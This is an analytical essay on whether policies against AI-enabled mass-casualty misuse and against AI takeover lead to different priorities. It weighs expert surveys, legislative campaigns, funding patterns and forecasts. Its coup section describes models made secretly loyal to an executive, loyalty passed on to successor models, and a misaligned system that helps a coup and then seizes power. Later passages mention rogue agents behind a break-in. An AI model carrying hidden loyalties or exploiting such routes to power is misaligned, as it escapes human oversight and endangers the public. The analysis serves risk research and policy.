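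Refusals and filters can stop customers from making weapons, but they do little against a chief executive who can order a version of the model without them. Shlegeris thinks AI companies often talk as if work on preventing misuse by customers also prevented misuse by powerful insiders. A commenter called jbash argued that the main danger isn't theft, because powerful people "will be fully authorized to misuse" the models. Shlegeris liked the comment and added it to his post.

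Another commenter partly disagreed. If the ordinary model reliably refuses to help with a coup, an executive who wants that help has to get a version without safeguards, and the company can require several people to approve that. So resistance to jailbreaks may help against insiders when a company combines it with good internal controls. It doesn't help if a government takes over the company and changes the rules, and safeguards against that would have to come from politics.

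In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo links the two dangers to opposite policies. People who worry about small groups usually fear that AI will spread too widely, while those who worry about large institutions fear that too few people will control it. He suspects that Democrats and Republicans lean in different directions, and he does not want AI safety to split the same way.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

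Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the most detailed argument that concentrated access is dangerous. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that did those jobs could remove this check.

The report describes three ways this could help a small group:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state persuades the military to buy robots that put his orders above the law.
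- **Secret loyalty.** An executive tells the company's AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model does the same to its successors, and eventually the army buys one.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning, and use it to overpower their opponents.

The plotters wouldn't need to control a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the other forces from intervening.

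Such a coup might be deadlier than earlier ones, because a ruler with an AI workforce would have much less need to keep subjects alive. Forethought warns that this concentration of power could lead to atrocities. Concentrated access to AI could therefore cause mass casualties as well as permanent dictatorship.

A coup leader who replaced human staff with AI could make an AI takeover easier, because few people would be left to notice that the AI had aims of its own. Forethought notes that a misaligned system might help a coup succeed and then seize power for itself. Audits for hidden objectives therefore help whether an executive inserted the objective or training produced it by accident.

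### One project or several?

The choice between restricting and spreading access is sharpest in proposals to merge Western AI development into a single government-backed project. A single project could end racing among Western companies, leaving more time for safety, and could concentrate security staff in one place. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a year, there would be a 27% chance of at least one theft. People worried about terrorists, or about a stolen model leading to takeover, therefore have a reason to favor a single project.

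If there were only one Western AGI project, nobody outside it would have models good enough to check its work. If its systems had a secret loyalty or a shared flaw, every government department that used them would have the same problem. Centralizing might also provoke China to speed up or try harder to steal the model weights. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it very unclear whether centralizing would be good overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. A reader objected that the danger of takeover or the spread of world-ending weapons might outweigh that concern.

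Access doesn't have to be all or nothing. Forethought recommends different rules for different abilities.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | People securing critical systems first, others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Planning and political strategy | The public where possible, otherwise many independent groups |

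Giving auditors, legislators from several parties and a few allied governments access to a dangerous model makes a secret coup much harder, and it need not give terrorists access. This removes much of the conflict between the two goals. But each new group is another possible source of leaks, so sharing access requires good security and records of how people use the model.

The remaining conflict comes mainly from different goals. Someone who cares only about preventing deaths may accept a small risk of a bloodless coup to keep weapons from thousands of possible attackers, while someone who cares only about preventing extinction may accept the same risk to get a slower and more secure project. A person who wants to protect humanity's whole future has to count permanent dictatorship as a disaster too, and will demand more checks on the people in charge. How many checks are worth their drawbacks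 still depends on how likely such a coup is, which nobody has measured.

### Which danger gets legislators to act?

Campaigners who fear an AI takeover might talk mainly about bioterrorism because it is easier to imagine. This also helps against takeover if it wins support for securing model weights or for independent testing. But if legislators adopt only filters for customers and checks on DNA orders, they may believe they have dealt with AI and do nothing more.

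The argument can also backfire when the evidence looks weak. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024) used early studies to argue against calls for regulation. RAND had found that the models of the time did not raise the risk of a biological attack, and OpenAI had found that GPT-4 gave at most mild help. Those findings are out of date for current models, but critics of regulation could use them to attack the whole case without discussing takeover.

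In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI tried the opposite approach and asked legislators to sign a statement that mentions extinction in its first sentence. Staffers and members of Parliament warned that nobody would sign. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that one in three of the legislators ControlAI met had signed. She found that showing them warnings of extinction from scientists and chief executives worked better than making the claim on her own authority.

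The campaign had 125 signatories by May 2026, after about sixteen months, according to an assessment that lgonza co-wrote. That is about 94 a year, compared with 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that seeks support for a particular bill. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, so they had a reason to choose flattering comparisons. But the signatures show that many legislators will publicly discuss extinction.

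They don't show that such legislators can pass a law. In March 2026 supporters proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes a separate bill against superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law. The AI industry also has far better access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI involving the industry or its supporters during the campaign, and about one involving ControlAI.

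The amendment defines an emergency to include major disruption to infrastructure and large-scale harm to human life, whatever the cause. The measure came from a campaign about extinction, but it could also help in a terrorist attack.

In the United States, the events of 2026 seem to have mattered more than either argument. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities worried members of Congress at a roundtable in April. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder, did not think AI would kill everyone but still urged the government to fund safety research seriously, which someone who feared extinction could also support.

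The Hugging Face break-in then gave Congress an example of AI agents causing harm without a human attacker. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill switch bill became public two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents it as a response to the incident. Lieu was probably already worried about AI, and the break-in gave him a better chance to act. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began.

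More proposals followed in September:

- Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act seeks national standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). This could help people find an escaped model.
- Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears of losing control of AI.
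- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy wanted developers and operators to face criminal and civil liability when AI agents hack someone, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. A company that has to pay for small break-ins has a reason to contain its agents before they can do worse.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Members of both parties were concerned, but that did not guarantee that a law would pass.

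This record is evidence about what prompted proposals, but it cannot separate the effect of the break-ins from that of years of campaigning. In an older experiment, Schiff and Schiff (2024) found that stories about AI persuaded American state legislators as effectively as expert information did, which suggests that both examples and expertise matter. The break-ins provided a story, and researchers who had studied loss of control could explain why it mattered.

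Voters also seem willing to hear about the risk of losing control of AI. In a survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 84% wanted Congress to address that risk. Support for oversight was lowest, at 59%, on the question about national-security testing. These figures probably overstate support, because the institute campaigns for AI safety and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Even so, the survey gives campaigners little reason to think they must present a concern about AI takeover as one about national security.

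The two goals compete for attention only if concern about one danger uses up legislators' time rather than making them more willing to consider the other. The British campaign offers some evidence that interest can grow. García Martínez later reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, who introduced her to colleagues. Harm from sexual deepfakes had also led some legislators to ask whether existing laws were good enough. Neither observation shows that a law against terrorism would lead to one against takeover, and legislators can lose interest after passing the easier law.

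García Martínez advises campaigners not to change their message for different audiences, because legislators will notice and stop trusting them. A campaigner who fears an AI takeover but talks only about terrorists risks losing that trust. They would also have little left to argue if the next laboratory trial found that AI barely helped.

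## Do experts and funders rank measures differently under the two goals?

No published survey seems to have asked experts to rank the same measures twice, once by how many deaths they would prevent and once by how much they would reduce the risk of extinction. The closest evidence comes from a survey that recorded each expert's specialty, from two lists of priorities, and from funders' choices.

### What 76 experts thought would work

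In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. Twenty-nine specialized in AI safety, 14 in discrimination, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and eight in critical infrastructure. All 76 used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," to judge whether each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks. They could also answer that they didn't know or that the measure wasn't yet feasible.

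The table shows the measures with the most support for each risk, counting everyone who agreed somewhat or strongly.

| Risk | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | Incident reports and shared security information, 91% | Outside audits before release, 87% | Risk assessments before release, 86% |
| Disruption of critical sectors | Incident reports and shared security information, 91% | Risk assessments before release, 82% | Outside audits, and outside checks on a company's testing, 79% each |
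| Harm to democracy | Incident reports and shared security information, 72% | Risk assessments before release, 70% | Access for vetted researchers, 68% |
| Bias and discrimination | Advanced model access for outside researchers, 80% | Outside audits before release, 79% | Risk assessments before release, 78% |

For weapons, filtering requests and answers came fourth with 84%. Training models to be harmless came joint last with 46%, although developers rely on it heavily. The experts may have scored it low because someone with the model's weights can easily undo it.

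The four risks did not include loss of control, so these ratings don't directly cover preventing a takeover. The weapons ratings are the closest to a ranking of measures by how well they prevent mass casualties, but most of those raters were not weapons specialists.

### Weapons experts and AI safety experts

Uuk and colleagues also had each expert pick the ten measures that would work best in combination, and published the choices by specialty. This is the best available comparison of people who study weapons with people who study AI safety, many of whom worry about takeover. Converting the published percentages back into numbers of people gives these shares for 16 of the 27 measures:

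| Measure | AI safety experts who chose it | Weapons experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before release | 76% | 58% |
| Incident reports and shared security information | 69% | 42% |
| Release in stages | 59% | 33% |
| Risk limits that halt development or release | 55% | 58% |
| Advanced information security | 52% | 42% |
| Risk assessments before release | 52% | 42% |
| Whistleblower protections | 52% | 50% |
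| Company governance focused on risk | 52% | 50% |
| Restrictions on what models can do | 52% | 33% |
| Bans on high-stakes uses | 52% | 25% |
| Filtering of requests and answers | 38% | 58% |
| Identity checks on customers | 38% | 33% |
| Access for vetted researchers | 21% | 50% |
| Careful selection of training data | 17% | 50% |
| Training models to be harmless | 17% | 25% |
| Risk assessments before development | 7% | 58% |

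The two groups' rankings of all 27 measures agreed only partly, with a rank correlation of about 0.39. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

The difference between the threats may explain part of the disagreement. Filtering and careful selection of training data keep outsiders from learning to make weapons from a model, and the weapons experts chose both measures more often. But there were only 12 of these experts, so a single changed choice shifts a measure's share by eight percentage points. Only the gap on risk assessments before development is too large to attribute easily to chance. Leaving out that measure raises the correlation to about 0.53.

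The two groups also disagreed no more than other pairs of specialists did. The same calculation gives 0.37 for the AI safety and discrimination experts, and 0.23 for the AI safety and democracy experts. If guarding against takeover required very different measures from guarding against weapons, the AI safety and weapons experts should have disagreed unusually strongly.

This is still weak evidence about the two goals. Uuk and colleagues asked for the best combination against systemic risks in general, so an AI safety expert could have been thinking about terrorists or biased hiring. The experts also had to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator was watching. These assumptions remove many of the practical problems that decide whether a measure works, and some participants objected that they were big "ifs." The experts did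 not have to consider cost either. There is also no record yet of audits preventing attacks, so the survey shows only that experts believe audits would work.

### Newer surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger survey, in which 272 experts ranked dangers instead of measures. The survey used the Delphi method over three rounds in late 2025: experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers.

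The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 dangers would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They made one estimate assuming the world carries on as usual and another assuming companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

| Danger | Carrying on as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
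| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The experts expected ordinary policy to remove a little under half of the risk from weapons and about half of the risk from misalignment, which suggests they did not see either threat as much easier to reduce. These estimates don't show which measures would reduce the risk, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short and each expert could imagine a different set of measures.

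The experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe to "dangerous capabilities", which include skills such as designing weapons, deceiving people and self-copying. These skills could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so the category does not belong to either threat. Saeri and colleagues reasonably argue that alignment, weight security and filtering could therefore reduce many risks at once, but their experts did not rate those measures. The estimates also use a mass-casualty threshold of a million deaths, so they can't show how the experts would have ranked the same dangers by their chance of causing extinction.

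Experts seem less united about rules based on computing power. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, from the University of Oxford, gathered the views of 166 experts in 2024. They generally agreed on having several kinds of threshold but were divided over the role of training compute. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, only six of the 29 AI safety experts and three of the 12 weapons experts chose advance registration of large training runs. Compute limits guard against AI takeover better than against terrorism, so a bigger difference between the two groups might have been expected. But registration is a much weaker measure than a cap on training, and experts who wanted a cap might have ignored it.

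### A list for takeover and a list for everything

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), by Open Philanthropy cofounder Holden Karnofsky, lists measures against AI takeover. He wanted each measure to help a little if it partly succeeded and a lot if it fully succeeded, even if people neglected the others. His four categories were alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security.

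In July 2026 Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published 11 priorities in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, with three main dangers in mind: loss of control, concentration of power and engineered pandemics. The two lists therefore allow a rough comparison between planning for takeover alone and planning for mass casualties as well.

| Todd's priority | Closest category in Karnofsky's list | Does it also reduce misuse? |
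|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster alignment and control research | Alignment research | Partly, through better refusals, though it can also help a bad owner |
| 2. Outside testing and compute tracking | Standards and monitoring | Yes, if the tests cover weapons |
| 3. Red lines, emergency plans and an off-switch | Standards and monitoring | Yes, but not for copies that nobody can trace |
| 4. Preparation for an international slowdown | Standards and monitoring, in part | It delays new dangers but leaves existing models in use |
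| 5. A balance of power | None | Yes for misuse by the powerful, but wider access could help terrorists |
| 6. Security at AI companies | Information security | Yes, until an equally capable open-weight model appears |
| 7. Pandemic defenses | None | Yes |
| 8. Preparation for problems after AGI | None | Very little |
| 9. Using AI for all this work | Part of alignment research and of the careful company | Yes, in cyberdefense and outbreak monitoring |
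| 10. Public understanding and training | None | Indirectly |
| 11. Research to improve the list | None | Indirectly |
| Not on Todd's list | A successful, careful AI company | Partly, since its safeguards cover only its own models |

Three of Karnofsky's four categories reappear in Todd's list, and all three can also reduce misuse. The fourth is the careful AI company, which could earn money for alignment research and use a lead of several months to automate that research. Karnofsky called helping AI companies the "trickiest and highest-downside" item, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's leaders will stay careful. He disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic.

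Pandemic defenses are the clearest example of a measure added out of concern about mass casualties. Todd considers this work unusually tractable, and none of it requires access to an AI company. Someone worried only about AI takeover would have less reason to include it, because it does more to save lives than to prevent extinction.

The lists can agree on a measure but differ on its details. Under Karnofsky's example of a safety standard, if a model seems able to copy itself and survive on its own, a company could not release it or build a much larger one without strong assurances of security and alignment. That rule would not cover a model that could teach four people to grow a plague but could not copy itself. The same testers could check for both abilities, but only if the standard included both.

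The overlap is also partly due to how each author chose his measures. Todd looked for measures that help, or at least do little harm, "according to many perspectives," which tends to exclude those on which the two goals conflict, such as racing or giving a single project control of the strongest models. Karnofsky chose to focus on misalignment but did not think it was the only danger. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) also covers how aligned AI could be catastrophic. Neither man ranked his items strictly, and Karnofsky thought most people could reasonably choose among his categories by personal fit. The lists are therefore better evidence about which measures belong in a plan than about which should come first.

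### What funders say and where the money goes

Funders describe the two goals as largely compatible. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has a fund for global catastrophic risks. In the fund's prospectus, it told donors that people who care mostly about current generations may prefer highly tractable work on disasters short of extinction, while longtermists put special weight on existential risk. It added that in practice the two approaches often lead to the same problems and solutions. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge has described such work as highly relevant to the health and well-being of people alive today.

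Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks," explaining that AI and biological risks could threaten many people in the near future and so were not only a longtermist concern. That is a good reason for the new name, but the new name doesn't show that the grants changed. A fund that hopes to attract donors with either goal also has an incentive to tell them that they want the same things.

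The distribution of money and staff looks less neutral. Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) drew on more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers. He estimated that philanthropists gave perhaps $30 million to nuclear security, almost none of it from effective altruists. In a comment under the post, he guessed that over 60% of effective altruists' resources for catastrophic risk went to AI safety or issues downstream of AI. He also wrote that even biosecurity specialists were concentrating heavily on where their field overlaps with AI.

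That pattern fits ranking measures by extinction prevention better than ranking them by deaths prevented. On Ord's estimates, when a funder counts only existential harm, nuclear security loses much more of its appeal than AI safety does. But a funder who counted deaths might also avoid nuclear security if governments already did most of the useful work or extra grants achieved little. The early 2024 figures don't show which explanation is right.

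Todd also thought it plausible that people working on AI risk focused too much on misalignment and too little on misuse or concentrated power. If so, their priorities favored preventing AI takeover even while funders said the two goals converged. His 2026 list includes sections on pandemics and the balance of power, which fits his earlier concern.

### Is it one small community agreeing with itself?

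Experts and funders may agree partly because they know, hire and pay one another. Three of the six researchers who wrote the 2024 survey, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The six researchers found participants partly through colleagues and professional networks, and only a quarter of the 303 people they approached took part. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of respondents. At least eight of the respondents they named also co-wrote the 2026 Delphi study.

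The two lists also come from a closely connected group, so they are not independent findings, though this doesn't make their advice wrong. 80,000 Hours disclosed in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was its largest financial supporter. Wiblin, who hosts the charity's podcast, explains that Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote that his playbook drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. Todd built his list by looking for agreement among the people he most respected in the field.

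Shared reading and shared colleagues can greatly reduce how much a survey reveals. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then *n* experts are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 76 experts and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about nine. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes would matter.

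Some evidence suggests that the agreement extends beyond AI safety. Among the 47 respondents to the 2024 survey who were not among its 29 AI safety experts, outside audits were still the most popular choice, with 27 picking them, followed by whistleblower protections with 26 and risk assessments before release with 25. People who study discrimination or power grids have no obvious reason to adopt the priorities of people who fear AI takeover. The Delphi study also drew on a much wider group, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded it.

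But the same researchers chose both the 47 respondents and the 27 measures they could select. The popular measures were also broad enough to suit almost any danger. A discrimination expert who supports audits may want tests for unfair decisions, a weapons expert may want tests of pathogen knowledge, and someone who fears an AI takeover may want tests for deception. All three would select the same measure, even though they disagree about what auditors should prioritize.

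The people behind the lists and the funders' statements belong to the same small community, which therefore probably explains much of the similarity between the two, but less of the support for audits and risk assessments. A fairer test would give one detailed list of measures to counterterrorism officials, epidemiologists and AI safety researchers, and have each person rank the measures once by expected deaths and once by the chance of extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers a survey of 111 national security practitioners, so it is possible to recruit such people, although that project also had support from the Future of Life Institute.

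## What would have to be true for the two rankings to differ?

Until somebody asks people to rank the same measures under both goals, we can at least calculate when one person's two rankings would differ, using a simple model, some guesses and a few published forecasts.

### A model with two threats

Suppose only two disasters could happen in the next decade: a mass-casualty attack by people misusing AI, and an AI takeover. Each has a probability *p* and, if it happens, an average death toll *D* and a chance *e* of killing everyone. The subscripts m and t mark the figures for misuse and takeover. A safety measure removes a share *a* of the misuse risk and a share *b* of the takeover risk. For now, all measures cost the same.

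Such a measure prevents *a* × *p*ₘ × *D*ₘ expected deaths from misuse and *b* × *p*ₜ × *D*ₜ from takeover. Dividing the total by *p*ₘ × *D*ₘ doesn't change which measure comes first, and it leaves a short score:

*a* + *k* × *b*

Here *k* is the weight of takeover relative to misuse. A person's goal affects the ranking only through *k*.

| Goal | Value of *k* |
|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | (*p*ₜ × *D*ₜ) ÷ (*p*ₘ × *D*ₘ) |
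| Lowest chance of extinction | (*p*ₜ × *e*ₜ) ÷ (*p*ₘ × *e*ₘ) |
| Fewest events above a casualty threshold | *p*ₜ ÷ *p*ₘ |

The last row assumes that every attack and every takeover kills enough people to pass the threshold.

Now compare two measures. Measure 1 does more against misuse, so *a*₁ is larger than *a*₂, and measure 2 does more against takeover, so *b*₂ is larger than *b*₁. Measure 1 comes first if *a*₁ + *k* × *b*₁ is larger than *a*₂ + *k* × *b*₂, which rearranges to:

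*k* < (*a*₁ − *a*₂) ÷ (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

The right-hand side is the critical *k* for that pair, which is measure 1's advantage against misuse divided by its disadvantage against takeover. The pair ranks differently under two goals only if the critical *k* lies between their values of *k*. If one measure is better against both threats, it ranks higher under any goal.

### DNA screening against alignment research

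If measure 1, screening DNA orders, removes 40% of the misuse risk and 2% of the takeover risk, and measure 2, alignment research, removes 5% and 20% respectively, the critical *k* is 0.35 ÷ 0.18, or about 1.94. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

The other inputs are also illustrative, though some have a source. Experts put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.5% for several levels of AI ability, which comes to 14% over a decade. We assume that the average attack kills a million people and has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. If AI takes over, Greenblatt's guesses imply four billion deaths on average and a 25% chance of extinction. The remaining input, the probability of takeover, is the most disputed, so we ask how high it must be for alignment research to rank first.

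| Goal | Alignment research comes first if the chance of takeover in the decade is above |
|---|---|
| Lowest chance of extinction | 0.0001% |
| Fewest expected deaths | 0.007% |
| Fewest events | 27% |

Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who wants to prevent extinction would choose differently between alignment research and screening only if they put the chance of takeover between about one in a million and seven in 100,000. Few people who have thought about the question would confidently put it that low. Above that range both choose alignment research, and below it both choose screening.

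The ranking depends on whether we count deaths or disasters. At a 10% chance of takeover, alignment research prevents about 80 million expected deaths and screening about eight million. But screening lowers the expected number of disasters by 0.058 and alignment research by only 0.027, because attacks are more common in the example and screening stops more of them. If we count disasters, screening ranks first until takeover becomes about twice as likely as an attack.

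Whether the two rankings differ depends largely on what someone means by mass-casualty prevention. If the goal is fewer deaths, the ranking is nearly the same as for extinction prevention, because a takeover would kill so many people. If the goal is fewer disasters, the rankings differ across most of the range that people argue about. A law with a threshold of 50 deaths is easily read as aiming for fewer disasters.

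Christiano's estimate for a single year was nearer 10% than 1%. Over a decade, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to just under 10%, and a yearly risk of 10% adds up to 65%. The 27% threshold corresponds to a yearly risk of about 3%. Someone whose yearly estimate is close to 10% would therefore choose alignment research even if their goal were to reduce the number of disasters.

At a 10% chance of takeover, screening prevents eight million expected deaths, but only 56,000 of them by stopping attacks. The rest come from its assumed 2% effect on takeover, which is the least certain number in the example. Anyone who takes the billions of deaths in a takeover seriously should judge even DNA screening mainly by whether it would hinder a hostile AI.

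### Why deaths and extinction usually agree

The two goals give different rankings over a range because takeover and misuse differ in the share of their expected deaths that would occur in an extinction. This share is a threat's chance of extinction times the world's population, divided by its average deaths. It is half for takeover and, with the inputs above, 0.8% for misuse. The ratio between the two shares is about 62, which is also the ratio between the 0.007% and 0.0001% in the table.

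If extinction accounted for the same share of deaths from misuse as from takeover, minimizing deaths and preventing extinction would always produce the same ranking, however likely each threat was. The rankings differ over a wider range of likelihoods if misuse attacks almost never threaten everyone, and over a narrower range if they have a real chance of doing so. If extinction accounted for a larger share of deaths from misuse than from takeover, preventing extinction would favor the measure against misuse whenever the rankings differed.

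### What published forecasts imply

The best-known forecasts of these inputs come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of specialists and superforecasters, rewarded for accuracy and for persuading one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

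The superforecasters gave estimates at several levels of severity, so we can see how *k* changes with the size of the disaster. The table combines their biological forecasts, from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, with the AI forecasts summarized by Hadshar.

| Disaster | Bioweapons or engineered pathogens | AI | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths, by 2050 | 2 events expected | 0.73% | 0.004 |
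| At least 100,000 deaths, by 2050 | 0.19 events expected | 0.73% | 0.04 |
| More than a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 0.8% | 2.13% | 2.7 |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% | 38 |

The AI figure in the upper two rows covers only catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, because there is no matching forecast for smaller ones, so those two values of *k* are too low. But the value for 100,000 deaths would have to be 50 times higher to reach the critical 1.94. Mass-casualty prevention covers both scales, but with the illustrative shares, these forecasters should put screening first to prevent attacks that kill 100,000 people and alignment research first to prevent catastrophes that kill 800 million.

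The categories don't match the model exactly, because not every engineered pathogen would involve AI and some of the AI catastrophes would be misuse. The table is better evidence that *k* rises steeply with severity than that *k* takes any particular value.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) shows the same pattern, though it is much older and more informal. People at a conference in Oxford gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median respondent put the chance that the largest engineered pandemic would kill at least a million people at 30%, at least a billion at 10% and everyone at 2%. For superintelligent AI, the figures were 10%, 5% and 5%. So *k* was about 0.3 for a million deaths, 0.5 for a billion and 2.5 for extinction. With these numbers, screening ranks first for both kinds of mass-casualty event and alignment research ranks first for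 extinction. This is the clearest published case of the two rankings differing.

The tournament's AI specialists put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and AI extinction at 3%, while its biorisk specialists put the same outcomes from engineered pathogens at 3% and 1%. That makes *k* equal to 4 for catastrophes and 3 for extinction. Alignment research still ranks first for both. But for another pair of measures, with a critical *k* of 3.5, the one against misuse would rank first for preventing extinction and second for preventing catastrophes.

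This is the reversed case described above, and it can also affect expected deaths. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.13% per decade. If attacks happen in 14% of decades, nearly one attack in a hundred would have to kill everyone, so the average attack would kill at least 73 million people instead of one million. With those inputs, the two rankings differ when the chance of takeover is between 0.5% and 1% per decade. In that range, someone minimizing deaths would choose alignment research and someone preventing extinction would choose DNA screening.

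Only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey, so the 1% deserves little weight. It is also hard to reconcile with their other answers. They expected more attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but their median forecast for attacks with at least 100,000 deaths was zero. They still thought extinction was a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two sets of answers, or may have been considering other routes to extinction, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. If they were considering that route, some of their 1% belongs under takeover, and *k* should be higher.

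### Does it matter more whom you believe?

A later project asked directly whether misuse or AI itself would be to blame for extinction. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, argue with one another for eight weeks in 2023. Their median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned group | Skeptics |
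|---|---|---|
| People using AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causing it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causing it by accident | 3% | 0.01% |
| *k* (both AI causes ÷ misuse) | 30 | 1 |

The concerned group, with a *k* of 30, should put alignment research first, while the skeptics, with a *k* of 1, should put DNA screening first even if they care only about preventing extinction. Two people with the same goal can therefore rank the measures in opposite orders because they disagree about the threats. The groups were small and adding medians is a rough method, but the thirtyfold gap is much larger than any likely rounding error.

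The skeptics' doubts about what AI could do also matter for the narrow range in which the rankings by deaths and by extinction risk differ. The only forecast in the tournament that falls in that range is the superforecasters' estimate for 2030, 0.01% for an AI catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction. In the example, the risk of an attack over those eight years is about 11%. If an AI catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity, *k* is about 0.8 for expected deaths and 9 for extinction. Someone with these beliefs should choose screening to reduce expected deaths and alignment research to reduce the risk of extinction.

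Building a policy on that estimate would be unwise. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. These results are a good reason to distrust very low estimates for the next few years, but they don't show that the specialists are right about 2100. Among all participants, accuracy on resolved questions was unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk.

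Underestimating AI progress probably biased *k* downward. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. But faster progress would also help attackers, so *k* wouldn't necessarily rise fivefold too.

### Newer forecasts

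The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median forecasts were 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid. These figures include misuse, so they can't be used directly as *k*. But even if takeover accounted for only a hundredth of the 1% forecast, its probability would be about 0.004% per decade, which is still within the range where the rankings by deaths and by extinction risk differ. If it accounted for a tenth, its probability would be about 0.04% per decade, well above that range.

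The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, which is much closer to the thresholds in state laws. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

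The lower the death threshold, the more of the events above it will be accidents that neither a terrorist nor a scheming AI intended. A model with only those two threats leaves these accidents out. Someone who wants the fewest events above 50 deaths should perhaps put making AI reliable in power grids and hospitals ahead of both screening and alignment research, even though this work may barely affect the chance of extinction.

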